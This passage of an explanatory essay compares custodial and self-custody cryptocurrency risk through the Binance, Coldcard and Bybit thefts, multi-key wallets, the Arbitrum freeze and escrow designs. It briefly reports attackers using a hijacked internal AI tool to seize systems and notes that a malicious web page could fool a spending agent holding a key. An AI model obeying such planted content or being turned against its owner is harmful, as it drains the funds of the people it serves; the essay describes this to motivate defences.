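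A single theft can also dominate average losses. EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026) describes a tally of 45 incidents in October 2026 with total losses of $6.469 billion, about $6.3 billion of it from one incident. The other 44 averaged roughly $4 million each. An estimate of the yearly risk of using a custodian would have been very different if calculated in November rather than September.

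### The Binance theft

Binance is a cryptocurrency exchange that holds its customers' coins. According to the company's incident report, as described in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers spent five months preparing the theft. In June an engineer on the wallet team searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a version that contained malware. The company noticed and gave him a new machine and new logins, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom.

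They next approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. In September someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company wrote to him on a recruitment platform. He went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool at Binance to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the wallet-signing service. Within four minutes they had drained 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five hot wallets. They then moved on to bitcoin and other coins. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

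The thieves apparently never copied a private key. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance reported no evidence that any had leaked. Even when a key stays secret, the signing service will use it for anyone whose request looks legitimate. Agents pose the same problem, as the hijacked AI tool shows. An agent or tool with access to sensitive systems is as useful to someone who has taken over an employee's computer as it is to the employee.

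Binance first suggested that one compromised laptop might have let an attacker submit unauthorised withdrawals, but days later, in its incident report of 3 November, it described the longer campaign. That report is also preliminary. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026), the company promised an independent review of its findings and is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them.

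Other intermediaries stopped part of the theft. Tether and Circle, which issue tokens meant to be worth one dollar each, can block any address that holds their tokens. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that the two companies froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main sweep. The attackers still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. By 3 November, Constantin reports, the amount frozen or intercepted had reached about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The freezes helped Binance, but the issuers can block any other holder just as quickly, so a person who holds dollar tokens under her own key doesn't have full direct control of them.

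Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals as a precaution. For a little over two days, even customers whose coins hadn't been stolen couldn't move them. Each payment they needed to make during that time counts against Binance's reliability, even though the suspension may have prevented worse errors.

Withdrawals began to reopen on 1 November. In the first nine and a half hours, customers withdrew $4.649 billion and deposited $1.01 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reports $3.64 Billion in Outflows After Withdrawal Restart* (2026). The net outflow was 2.1% of Binance's reported $171 billion in assets. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026) put the net outflow at $4.72 billion, about 3% of the assets on the platform, so nearly all the money stayed. The reopening was gradual, and Binance did not announce until 26 November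 that it had restored withdrawals, apart from some networks under maintenance or upgrade. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) adds that the company warned customers about fraudsters, saying it would never charge for faster withdrawals or ask them to move funds to a "Binance vault".

Binance promised from the start to cover every loss. In an update on 31 October, Binance (2026) said it had replaced 90% of the losses, including all of the stolen bitcoin and ether, and explained that the remaining tokens were harder to buy in large amounts. The money came from the company's own treasury, an emergency fund called SAFU, and part of a separate insurance fund for futures trading. According to *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026), Binance had reimbursed its users by 3 December, and the emergency fund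 held about $500 million.

The largest theft in this history ended with customers made whole, which counts in favour of custodians, but customers may not be as fortunate after the next one. If $500 million is half of a full emergency fund, a full one would cover less than a sixth of a loss this size. The customers therefore depended on Binance having billions more to spend, which most custodians don't have. They also depended on its willingness to pay, because its first statement promised to cover all losses but included a notice below that promise reserving the right to amend or cancel the announcement at any time.

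Pooling customers' funds also offers some protection. The theft came to about 3.7% of Binance's reported assets. If the company had been unable to cover any of the loss itself and had spread it across customers in proportion to their balances, each would have lost less than 4%. By contrast, a thief who gets one person's private key usually takes everything at that address.

### The Coldcard thefts

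Three months earlier, thieves had robbed many people who had no custodian. The victims used Coldcard, a hardware wallet for bitcoin that is popular with people who take security seriously. *A shocking storage exploit bankrupts Bitcoiners* (Centers, 2026) explains that a bug in the wallet's firmware, its built-in software, weakened the secret keys that protected customers' money. The flaw was five years old, according to PYMNTS's *Coldcard Wallet Attack Losses Approach $89 Million* (2026).

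A private key is safe because it comes from a range of numbers too large for anyone to search. If a device draws its keys from a much smaller range, a thief can generate the likely ones, work out which addresses they control, and check the public ledger to see which hold money. The thief doesn't need access to the device, so owners can lose their coins even if they keep the device in a safe, never type the key into a computer and never fall for a fake website.

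*Coldcard wallet attack drains up to $89M in Bitcoin from 1,200+ addresses* (Price, 2026) reports that attackers may have taken roughly $70 million in under an hour. By the afternoon of 1 August, researchers at Galaxy had identified three waves of suspected theft. Centers puts the total at 1,367 bitcoin from 4,585 addresses, worth about $88.6 million. The average is around $19,000 per address, although one person can own several addresses.

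Direct control gave these owners one advantage over Binance's customers. Anyone who heard the warning in time could move her coins to a new, stronger key without asking permission. But a hardware wallet maker doesn't hold the coins, so it couldn't suspend transfers while people slept. With no pool to spread the loss across, some owners lost everything at an address while others with the same device lost nothing.

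The case also weakens a common argument for self-custody, that a thief has to attack each owner separately. Coldcard's customers had kept all four powers, but they all relied on one company to generate their keys properly. The flaw their devices shared made their losses correlated, as pooled funds do for a custodian's customers.

### A thousand customers

The 10,000 savers in the earlier example faced the same expected loss with or without a custodian. The choice is harder when a custodian lowers the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 people with equal savings keep their own keys, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of losing everything. On average, 20 people lose their savings each year. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies from year to year, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4.

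Now suppose all 1,000 move to one custodian that has a 1% chance per year of failing completely, with no compensation. The average falls to 10 victims per year, but in any given year either nobody loses their funds or all 1,000 people do.

| | Own keys, separate losses | One custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims per year | 20 | 10 |
| Typical year | About 15 to 25 | 0 |
| One year in a hundred | 31 or more | 1,000 |

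If losses are independent, a year with more than 40 victims should happen less than once in 10,000 years. But a shared device can have a flaw that empties everyone's wallet. If the 2% consists of a 1.5% chance of an independent loss and a 0.5% chance of such a flaw, the average is still about 20 victims a year, but all 1,000 people lose their savings in one year out of 200.

If Ines cares only about her own savings and nobody will compensate her either way, she should choose the custodian. It gives her a 1% chance of losing everything instead of 2%, and if she does lose her savings, it doesn't help her that 980 other people still have theirs. In some other situations, the custodian can be the worse choice despite its lower average loss.

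Ines may be better off holding her savings herself if she can insure against a loss that affects only her but not against the custodian's collapse. Suppose insured self-custody costs 2% of her savings per year and the alternative is an uninsured custodian. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, Ines should prefer the insurance only if these savings are more than about four-fifths of everything she owns. Another standard assumption, which treats her as more cautious, lowers the threshold to about half.

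In practice such insurance would be hard to sell, because an owner can't prove that she has lost a key. She could file a false claim, wait a year and spend the coins. The same difficulty makes estimates of lost bitcoin unreliable, and it makes the custodian more attractive than the comparison with an insured owner suggests.

Damage can also grow faster than the number of victims. If the 1,000 customers are workshops that buy from each other, 20 failures would hurt the trade, but 1,000 would also ruin suppliers and employees who never owned any cryptocurrency. A regulator responsible for the whole group should worry about this more than any single customer does.

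The last difficulty is knowing whether the custodian's risk is 1%. A 2% loss rate among 1,000 separate owners becomes visible within a year or two, but a custodian's rate of total failure takes much longer to estimate. If the true chance of failure is 1% per year, about 90% of custodians will get through ten years without failing, but if it is 5%, about 60% still will. Ten years without a failure are therefore weak evidence that using a custodian is safer than keeping one's own key, and the average loss with a custodian may be higher even if it looks lower.

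Even without knowing exactly how often custodians fail, Ines can reduce her chance of losing everything by splitting her savings equally between two of them. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, her chance of losing everything that year falls from 1% to 0.01%. Her chance of losing half rises to about 2%, so her average loss is unchanged. Independence matters more than the number of custodians, because two that run the same signing software can fail on the same day.

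## Wallets that divide control between several parties

Splitting savings between two custodians still leaves all of the money with companies. Wallet designers can instead spread the risk by making each transfer depend on several keys, people or rules, so that a single mistake or theft isn't enough to lose the money and no company has to hold it.

### The case for self-custody

The best-known advocate of these wallets is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a public ledger that records payments and runs programs. In his 2021 essay on social recovery wallets, he accepts that people lose keys and calls for a wallet that has no single point of failure and demands little thought from its owner. He objects to custodians because they can fail without warning. Posting on Reddit as vbuterin, in *Ethereum Social Custody*, he warns that people can lose their money when a company that "seemed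 trustworthy" turns out not to be. He keeps most of his money in a wallet with several keys.

The Trustless Manifesto, which Buterin and other Ethereum researchers published in 2025, extends the argument to whole systems. It accepts intermediaries that anyone can replace and objects to those that users can't do without. It also warns that dependence usually builds up gradually, one convenience at a time. In March 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the network's development, adopted a 38-page mandate in the same spirit. Blockchain Commons' *Sanctuary Exodus* quotes Buterin's aim to "enable cooperation without coercion, domination or rugpulling". (In a rug pull, insiders run off with the users' money.)

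The argument's strongest point is its distinction between mistakes and disloyalty. Better wallets can make lost keys rarer without giving anyone new power over the owner. A custodian's conduct depends on its finances, its staff and its government, and any of these can change after the customer deposits her coins. But these wallets also have to work for people who know less than Buterin does. In February 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin calls for wallet security focus*, he said that plenty of people had lost huge amounts through loss rather than theft.

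### Six ways to divide control

A *multi-signature wallet* on Ethereum is a small program on the ledger that stores a list of keys and the number of signatures a transfer needs. Suppose Ines lists three keys, one on her phone, one on a hardware wallet at home and one with her sister, and requires two signatures. To pay a timber merchant, she proposes the transfer on her phone and signs it. The proposal goes to the other keyholders, and one of them signs too. Anyone can submit the signed transfer to the network. The program releases the coins after checking that two different keys from the list have signed exactly this transfer.

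*Threshold signing* gives a similar result with one ordinary key. Each device holds only a share of the key, never the whole, and two of the three devices exchange messages to compute a signature. The signature and address look normal to the network, so the method works on ledgers that can't run programs, but outsiders can't see how many parties took part. In *Lessons Not Learned*, Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) studied thefts from bridges, which move tokens between ledgers. They found that one party at the bridge Multichain controlled the whole signing system and could move the funds alone.

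In a *social recovery* wallet, the owner signs everyday payments with a single key and names guardians who can replace it. In an example from IPTF, a privacy task force at the Ethereum Foundation, an owner loses a phone, and three of five guardians (two friends' wallets and a hardware wallet) sign a request for a new key. The wallet then waits before making the change, and an owner who still has the old key can cancel during that time. A 36-hour wait lets the owner recover her money sooner than a 14-day wait, but leaves her less time to notice an attempt to steal it.

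Guardians can steal, be tricked or lose their own wallets, as *Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism* points out, and a government could force them to hand over the owner's funds. The proposed remedy is for the owner to fix the new key in advance, so that guardians can start a recovery but can't choose who benefits. IPTF adds that guardians may become unreachable over the years without the ledger showing it. Guardians are also hard to find, since many people don't have five friends with cryptocurrency wallets. A draft standard from Ethereum Improvement Proposals would let friends and relatives without blockchain accounts serve as guardians.

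The other three designs use rules to restrict payments. With a *spending limit*, the wallet's program refuses any payment that would take the day's total over a cap, unless a second key signs. With a *delayed withdrawal*, the program holds each transfer Ines announces for perhaps 48 hours, during which she can cancel it. The delay helps only if she or someone else is watching. A *temporary key*, often called a session key, is an additional key that her main key authorises for a narrow purpose, such as paying one supplier up to $200 before Friday. The program checks every request against those terms.

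| | Act | Approve | Stop | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-signature or threshold signing | Shared: one keyholder proposes, others must sign | Shared | Unchanged | Shared |
| Social recovery | Left, but delayed after a lost key | Left | Gained over recoveries: the owner can cancel one | Left, though enough guardians can take it over after the wait |
| Spending limit | Capped | Needed again only above the cap | Unchanged | Capped, so leaving takes longer |
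| Delayed withdrawal | Delayed | Left | Gained until the wait ends | Delayed |
| Temporary key | Shared with the key's user, within a cap | Given once, in advance | Gained over future payments: the owner can cancel the key | Left |

Most of these wallets take away some of Ines's direct control, since she can no longer empty her account immediately and on her own. But she chooses who shares control and what rules apply.

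### The arithmetic of two keys out of three

Suppose each of Ines's three keys has a 5% chance of being lost over some period, independently of the others. She loses access if she loses two or all three. The chance of losing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, for a total of about 0.7%. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen, the same calculation gives a thief about a 0.12% chance of getting at least two.

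| Signatures needed | Owner loses access | Thief can spend |
|---|---|---|
| One key, no copy | 5% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.001% |

Backup keys that each work alone protect against loss but make theft easier, and requiring every key does the opposite. Requiring any two of three keys protects against both loss and theft better than a single key does, which explains much of this arrangement's popularity.

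These figures assume that the keys are compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that affects every key at once, such as a hacked program that all the signers use, the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring three of five keys instead of two of three would cut the independent risk to 0.008%, but the total would still be about 1%.

### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept ether, Ethereum's currency, in a cold wallet that needed three signatures. Its signers used the website of Safe, a popular multi-signature wallet. On 21 February 2025, they set out to move coins to a wallet for everyday use, a transfer that Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes as routine.

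Attackers had already taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the new code did. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code swapped in a different transaction just before the signature, then put the original details back, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. The site worked normally for other customers.

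The transaction they actually signed sent no coins, and all the signatures were valid. A Safe wallet stores the address of the code that sets its rules. The transaction made the wallet run the attackers' code, which replaced that address with the address of rules they had written. The attackers then drained more than $1.4 billion.

The signers' own devices should have been a second check. Rivas and colleagues don't establish which devices the signers used. Some devices would have shown only data that no human can read, while others would have shown the transaction's fields, where the main clue was an operation type of 1 instead of the usual 0. That might not have worried anyone, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of this type before. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed last and later said the transaction had been masked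 for all the signers.

Three signatures gave Bybit little more protection than one, because all three signers relied on the same web page. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that investigators found altered code in browser files from all three signers' computers. Someone had removed that code from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) notes that auditors had examined the wallet's program but not the approval interface. It also reports that attacks on people caused between 65% and 75% of annual cryptocurrency losses from 2023 to 2025.

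Signers therefore need separate ways of reading a transaction as well as separate keys. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program, limited to plain transfers that a device can display in words, and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) goes further by having each independent signer work out for itself what the exact bytes would do, then compare the result with the customer's request and a budget. European card and bank payments have a related safeguard, a confirmation code that becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes.

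The number of keys also doesn't show whether independent parties hold them. Ahmadvand and colleagues ask whether the signers share an organisation, a cloud account, a data provider or the software that reads the ledger, because different addresses may all belong to one party. A low threshold increases the risk. Harmony's bridge needed only two of its five keys, and attackers who gained control of two in 2022 took $100 million, according to *SoK* (2025).

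### Why pausing should be easier than resuming

If a thief gets past the keys, the remaining defence is to slow the losses and stop them. Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate that a thief facing a withdrawal limit can take at most *C* + *r* × *t*, where *C* is the allowance at the start, *r* is how fast it refills and *t* is the time until someone halts transfers. With a $1 million allowance that refills at $1 million a day, a halt after one hour limits the loss to about $1.04 million.

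In a simulated replay of 72 bridge attacks from 2021 to July 2026, putting a withdrawal limit and an emergency stop wherever funds could leave reduced losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million. This result depends on good conditions, because the model assumes that the thief can't remove the controls and that someone notices the attack. In 2022, the operators of the Ronin bridge took six days to notice that $624 million had gone. Even with that delay, the same formula puts the loss at $7 million. The limit also makes honest customers wait, because their withdrawals count toward it.

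In some systems one person or a small group can pause transfers, while a larger group must agree to resume them. Suppose five people watch a system and each has an even chance of noticing an attack in time. They stop the attack 97% of the time if any one of them can pause transfers, but only half the time if three must agree. Letting any one of them pause transfers also makes false alarms more likely. If each watcher's key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, there is nearly a 10% chance that a thief could trigger a pause. That risk can be reasonable if the pause key can't move any money, which is why Ahmadvand and colleagues tell operators to keep the two kinds of key apart.

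Resuming by mistake is worse than pausing by mistake, because a thief still in the system can take the remaining funds. But a high approval threshold for resuming also lets a few holdouts keep everyone's money locked up. Ahmadvand and colleagues rate a pause lower if it has no end date and no way for users to exit, since an indefinite freeze is "itself a denial of withdrawal".

### The Arbitrum freeze

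The Arbitrum network processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. Holders of its ARB token vote on its rules through the Arbitrum DAO, but in an emergency nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can act without a vote of token holders. In April 2026 attackers stole $292 million from a bridge run by KelpDAO, and some of the money reached Arbitrum. Late on 20 April the council froze about 30,766 ether, worth over $71 million. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had supplied information about the attackers' identity.

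The council didn't have the thief's key, so it temporarily changed a program on Ethereum to let it send a transaction in the thief's name, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). It moved the coins to an address from which only a further governance decision could release them, and restored the program in the same step. A council member says in Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* that the debate beforehand took "countless hours".

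Releasing the money was harder. In May token holders voted to give it to a fund for the victims, with 90.96% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then a federal court in New York had barred the DAO from moving it. The news site Unchained explains that families with unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea had claimed the ether as North Korean property. The court later allowed a transfer to Aave, a lending service affected by the theft, but did not resolve the dispute between the victims and the families, according to Index.vn's *Manhattan court allows transfer of $71 million in ETH from Arbitrum DAO*.

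On 30 October the council used the same power on 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB from the Binance theft. Binance then asked token holders to return the coins and estimated that the process would take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). It also promised to cover any legal liability council members might face, without limit. By December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, above the required minimum of 150 million, as CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports.

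Critics say such powers amount to custody. Several people who replied to the council's April announcement supported the freeze but worried about what it revealed. One of them, Robby Greenfield, called the ability to impersonate any address "a general-purpose power embedded in the upgrade authority", which nothing limits to stolen money. Others complained that the council had published no criteria for using it. According to the news site ForkLog, the New York court papers also treated the DAO much like a custodian, listing it as the temporary owner of the coins.

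By Seymour and Goodell's definitions, the critics are largely right about Arbitrum. The council can shut a holder out and move her coins, so it can take both possession and control. Unlike an ordinary custodian, it needs nine people to act, and it acts on a public ledger, where it can't secretly lend the coins out. A power that only blocked transfers and expired after a week would be much weaker, but it couldn't have moved the stolen ether out of the thief's reach. Moving the ether recovered about a quarter of what KelpDAO's bridge lost.

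### Limited wallets for AI agents

Developers now use the same wallet components to let AI agents spend money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) distinguishes delegated execution, in which an agent acts under permissions from its user, from autonomous signing, in which the agent signs for itself. Giving an agent an ordinary private key is the riskiest version, because the user could lose everything at that address if a malicious web page fools the agent.

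*Agentic wallet contracts*, from TON, another public ledger, describes a design that limits the user's losses. The agent creates its own key, and the user sets up a separate wallet that accepts it. The agent can spend whatever that wallet contains, but it can't touch the user's main wallet. The user can withdraw the money and replace or cancel the agent's key. If Ines deposits $300 for the month's bills, she can lose at most $300, though the agent could spend all of it before she reacts. The design is an unaudited preview, and TON advises developers to experiment only on its test network.

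The deposit acts as a spending limit that the ledger enforces. The limit still holds if an attacker takes over the agent, the agent's provider or Ines's laptop, as long as her own key is safe. A company's server can also enforce a $300 cap, but the company can raise it, and so can an intruder with the right access. If the agent also holds a key that works without the server, it can spend past the cap.

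A server that enforces limits can compare an invoice with last month's, look up the merchant or convert a price into dollars, whereas a program on the ledger has access to little beyond the amount, the recipient and the time unless someone feeds it more data. Staff can also make an exception for an urgent payment, which a ledger program doesn't allow. A ledger program's rules aren't always fixed, however, because many programs have an upgrade key that can replace them. At DIMO, one of the projects that Ahmadvand and colleagues studied, the theft came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade. The researchers give their highest rating only to programs that nobody can change or that make every upgrade wait at least 48 hours.

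Ines could use both, with a small deposit on the ledger to cap spending and a server to check for odd invoices within that cap. Neither would catch every bad purchase. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that checking whether a person or account had authorisation is no longer enough, and that the key question is whether each important step "remained inside the principal's mandate". A mandate such as "buy good oak at a fair price" can't be fully expressed as an amount and an address. A server could flag an unusual price, but it can't tell whether the wood is damp, whether Ines needed it this month, or whether the seller of her lathe will ever ship it.

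## Escrow: giving up the power to take money back

Wallets can protect Ines's money, but they don't help the seller of the lathe she is buying, who could ship it and never be paid. Suppose the price is 100, and giving up the lathe and shipping it costs him 80. If he has only her promise to pay on arrival, he should ship only if he thinks she is more than 80% likely to pay.

Escrow raises that chance by putting Ines's 100 where she can't reach it. If she could take the deposit back, it would be worth no more to the seller than her promise. Losing the power to withdraw is therefore the purpose of escrow, whereas a custodian's customer merely tolerates losing some of that power.

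### Binding yourself so that others will trust you

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up an option can strengthen a person's position by changing what others expect. One of his examples is a company's right to be sued. This legal privilege sounds like a burden, but without it nobody would lend to the company, because no court could enforce its promises.

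*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster, is about people who bind themselves for their own protection. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship has passed. A delayed-withdrawal wallet similarly protects its owner from her own haste. Escrow is closer to Schelling's example, because the seller is worried that Ines will change her mind and Ines herself isn't.

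*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Ines's deposit is a credible commitment, but it doesn't bind the seller, who could still ship a broken lathe or none at all. Escrow therefore also needs to allow refunds and have a way to decide who gets the money.

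### Four ways to hold the money

Ines sends the 100 to a human escrow agent, who tells the seller it has arrived. The seller ships the lathe and passes on a tracking number. Ines then has a few days to inspect the lathe. If she accepts it or lets the period run out, the agent pays the seller. If she complains, the agent looks at photos, messages and delivery records and decides. She usually has to send the lathe back to get a refund. The agent can stall at any stage or keep the money. Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues also object, in *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies*, that such an agent has to act in every trade, even when nobody complains.

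A three-key arrangement prevents the middleman from taking the money alone. Ines deposits the 100 at an address that releases money only when two of three parties (Ines, the seller and an arbiter) sign. If she likes the lathe, she and the seller sign a payment to him, and the arbiter does nothing. If they disagree, the arbiter signs with whichever of them seems to be in the right, either to pay the seller or to refund Ines.

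The arbiter could still be the seller's friend, or the seller under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that no protocol can prevent this, because any arbiter must be able to award the money over the loser's objection. An arbiter can also refuse to rule until someone offers a bribe. The buyer and seller can partly remedy this by choosing a group of arbiters together, so that cheating requires a majority of the group to collude with one of the traders.

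One side may also stop responding. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) reports that an early version of OpenBazaar, an online marketplace that used three keys, had no time limit, and that many buyers never released the money after their goods arrived. A time limit fixes this, but it has to favour one side. If the money goes to the seller when time runs out, a buyer who falls ill may pay for a lathe that never came. If it goes back to the buyer, she can keep both the lathe and the money by doing nothing.

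A dual-deposit contract does without an arbiter by giving both sides something to lose. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed one for digital goods, such as a file of cutting plans:

1. The seller publishes a contract on the ledger with the price, his deposit and the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents.
2. Ines pays in the price plus a deposit of her own.
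3. The seller sends her the encrypted file. She decrypts it and checks the fingerprint.
4. If she accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back.
5. If she complains, she gives the contract what the seller sent, and the contract checks the fingerprint. A seller who sent the wrong file loses his deposit, and Ines gets all her money back. If the file was right, she loses her deposit and the seller gets the price.

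Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that if both sides are selfish and rational, honesty is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing course at any stage. But if Ines never responds, the price and both deposits stay locked forever. With deposits of 50 each, her silence costs her 50 and the seller 150. A selfish buyer would accept the file to avoid that loss, but the proof doesn't cover spiteful buyers, who might give up the money to hurt the seller.

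Physical goods, such as a lathe, have no digital fingerprint that a contract can check. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a version of escrow for them. For an item priced at 100, the buyer and seller each deposit 200. Once the buyer confirms receipt, the seller withdraws 300 and the buyer withdraws 100. The buyer can still choose not to confirm, but she then loses the 100 she would have got back. Goharshady (2021) argues in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* that nobody can trade physical goods securely on a ledger without one of the three things in the title.

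A program can also release the money based on a data feed. It holds Ines's 100, reads the carrier's tracking records, and pays the seller two days after the status changes to "delivered". If the status hasn't changed to "delivered" within 30 days, it refunds her. Nobody has to make a judgement, but the feed can fail or be wrong. Even an accurate feed shows only that a parcel arrived, so a seller who ships a box of bricks still gets paid.

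| | Who can block or delay | Who can steal |
|---|---|---|
| Human agent | The agent, or either trader by starting a dispute | The agent, or anyone who robs the agent |
| Three keys and an arbiter | One trader, until the arbiter rules, or for good if the arbiter never does | The arbiter together with one trader |
| Dual deposit | The buyer, by staying silent | Nobody can take the locked money, but the buyer can destroy it |
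| Data feed | Whoever runs the feed, or the carrier | A seller who fakes a delivery, or anyone who can rewrite the program |

### How often can an arbiter be wrong?

Suppose every trade ends in a dispute. This is plausible if complaining is free, because a selfish buyer who already has her lathe loses nothing by asking for a refund. Let *e* be the probability that the arbiter picks the wrong side. On average, a seller who delivers earns 100(1 − *e*) − 80, and a seller who ships nothing earns 100*e*.

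| Arbiter's error rate | Delivering earns | Cheating earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 15% | 5 | 15 |
| 25% | −5 | 25 |

The seller delivers only if the arbiter's error rate, *e*, is below 10%. In general, *e* has to be below half the seller's profit margin, so a seller who makes 4 on a price of 100 needs an arbiter who is wrong less than 2% of the time. That is hard to achieve when the arbiter works from photos and tracking numbers.

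An arbiter may also favor one side. If the arbiter wrongly refunds a share *a* of honest sales and wrongly pays a share *b* of dishonest ones, the seller delivers if *a* + *b* is below 20%. Always believing the buyer makes *b* zero, but if every buyer complains, it also makes *a* 100%, and no honest seller would ship anything.

The arbiter can make more errors if buyers make fewer false complaints. If buyers dispute every failed delivery but only 5% of honest ones, the limit on *e* rises from 10% to about 19%. Deposits can discourage false complaints. Suppose each side deposits an extra 100, which the loser forfeits to the winner. A buyer who has her lathe but complains anyway gains 200 if the arbiter errs and loses 100 otherwise, so complaining doesn't pay if *e* is below one third. Cheating doesn't pay for the seller at that error rate either, so even a mediocre arbiter can support honest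 trade. However, people who can't afford the deposit can't take part.

### Does escrow reduce fraud?

In *Efficiency in the trust game*, Bracht and Feltovich (2007) tested deposits in a laboratory. An investor could give 2 units of money to another participant, the allocator, and the money then grew to 8 units. The allocator either split the 8 units evenly or kept them all. In some versions, the allocator first put a deposit in escrow, which he lost if he kept all 8 units. A deposit above 4 units makes splitting the better choice for a selfish allocator.

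With a large enough deposit, investors generally invested and allocators generally shared. With a small deposit or none, investing and sharing both became less common over the rounds, and in some cases investment fell to zero. When allocators could choose the large deposit, they nearly always did, because they also earned more that way. This is good evidence that people respond to a penalty that always falls on the right person, though a real arbiter doesn't always penalize the right person.

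Field evidence is less encouraging. Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, studied 466,714 sales on AlphaBay, an illegal online market where buyers couldn't go to court. About 80% of the listings used escrow, and the rest required payment in advance. They compared listings by the same seller from around the same time, controlling for the drug, quantity and price. Listings with escrow sold 5.4 fewer items each, against an average of about 15 across all listings. Escrow increased sales only for purchases above roughly $1,100.

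The study measured sales, not fraud, so escrow may have prevented thefts even where it reduced trade. Sellers also chose which listings to offer with escrow, and they may have dropped it for the products they expected to sell best. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a seller with many good reviews has a lot to lose by stealing $50, so buyers hardly need escrow. But a single large sale could be worth more to him than his reputation. Ines would therefore benefit more from escrow when buying a lathe from a stranger than when reordering screws.

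The market that held the money could also steal it. Evolution, another drug market, attracted users by promising that central escrow would reduce fraud. According to Motherboard, a user who claimed access to the market's internal systems said the administrators had closed the site and taken the money in escrow. Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals*, citing the US Justice Department, reports that the administrators of Wall Street Market tried to take about $11 million held in escrow and user accounts. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Incognito Market's administrators apparently took millions and then demanded between $100 and $20,000 from each user to keep transaction and chat records private.

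It can even be hard to tell whether there was a theft. When Abacus Market went offline in July 2025, TRM Labs judged in *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* that its operators had probably run off with the money, but couldn't rule out a secret police seizure. All these holders were criminals, so the cases are poor evidence of how often licensed escrow companies steal.

### Card payments

Goldfeder and colleagues count card payments as a kind of escrow because the card company can undo them. In ordinary escrow, though, the seller waits for his money, and once the agent releases it, it is usually his for good. With a card, he gets paid sooner, but Ines can ask her bank weeks later to reverse the payment (a chargeback). The seller carries the risk that she will misuse this right.

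When a thief shops with a stolen card, the cardholder gets a refund, and sellers and intermediaries such as card companies bear the cost, according to AIER, an American economics institute. Sellers accept this risk because many customers would otherwise not pay a stranger in advance. Card refunds also require an intermediary with its own money, because the seller may have spent the payment or disappeared by the time the buyer complains. An escrow agent needs much less capital because it still holds the disputed money.

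### Escrow for AI agents

Programs that hire other programs have the same problem as Ines and the seller, but fewer remedies. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that courts can't help, because nobody can sue an AI agent. In Schelling's terms, the agent lacks the right to be sued, so it can't make a promise that others will rely on. The paper proposes using a single program on a ledger as the contract, escrow agent and court.

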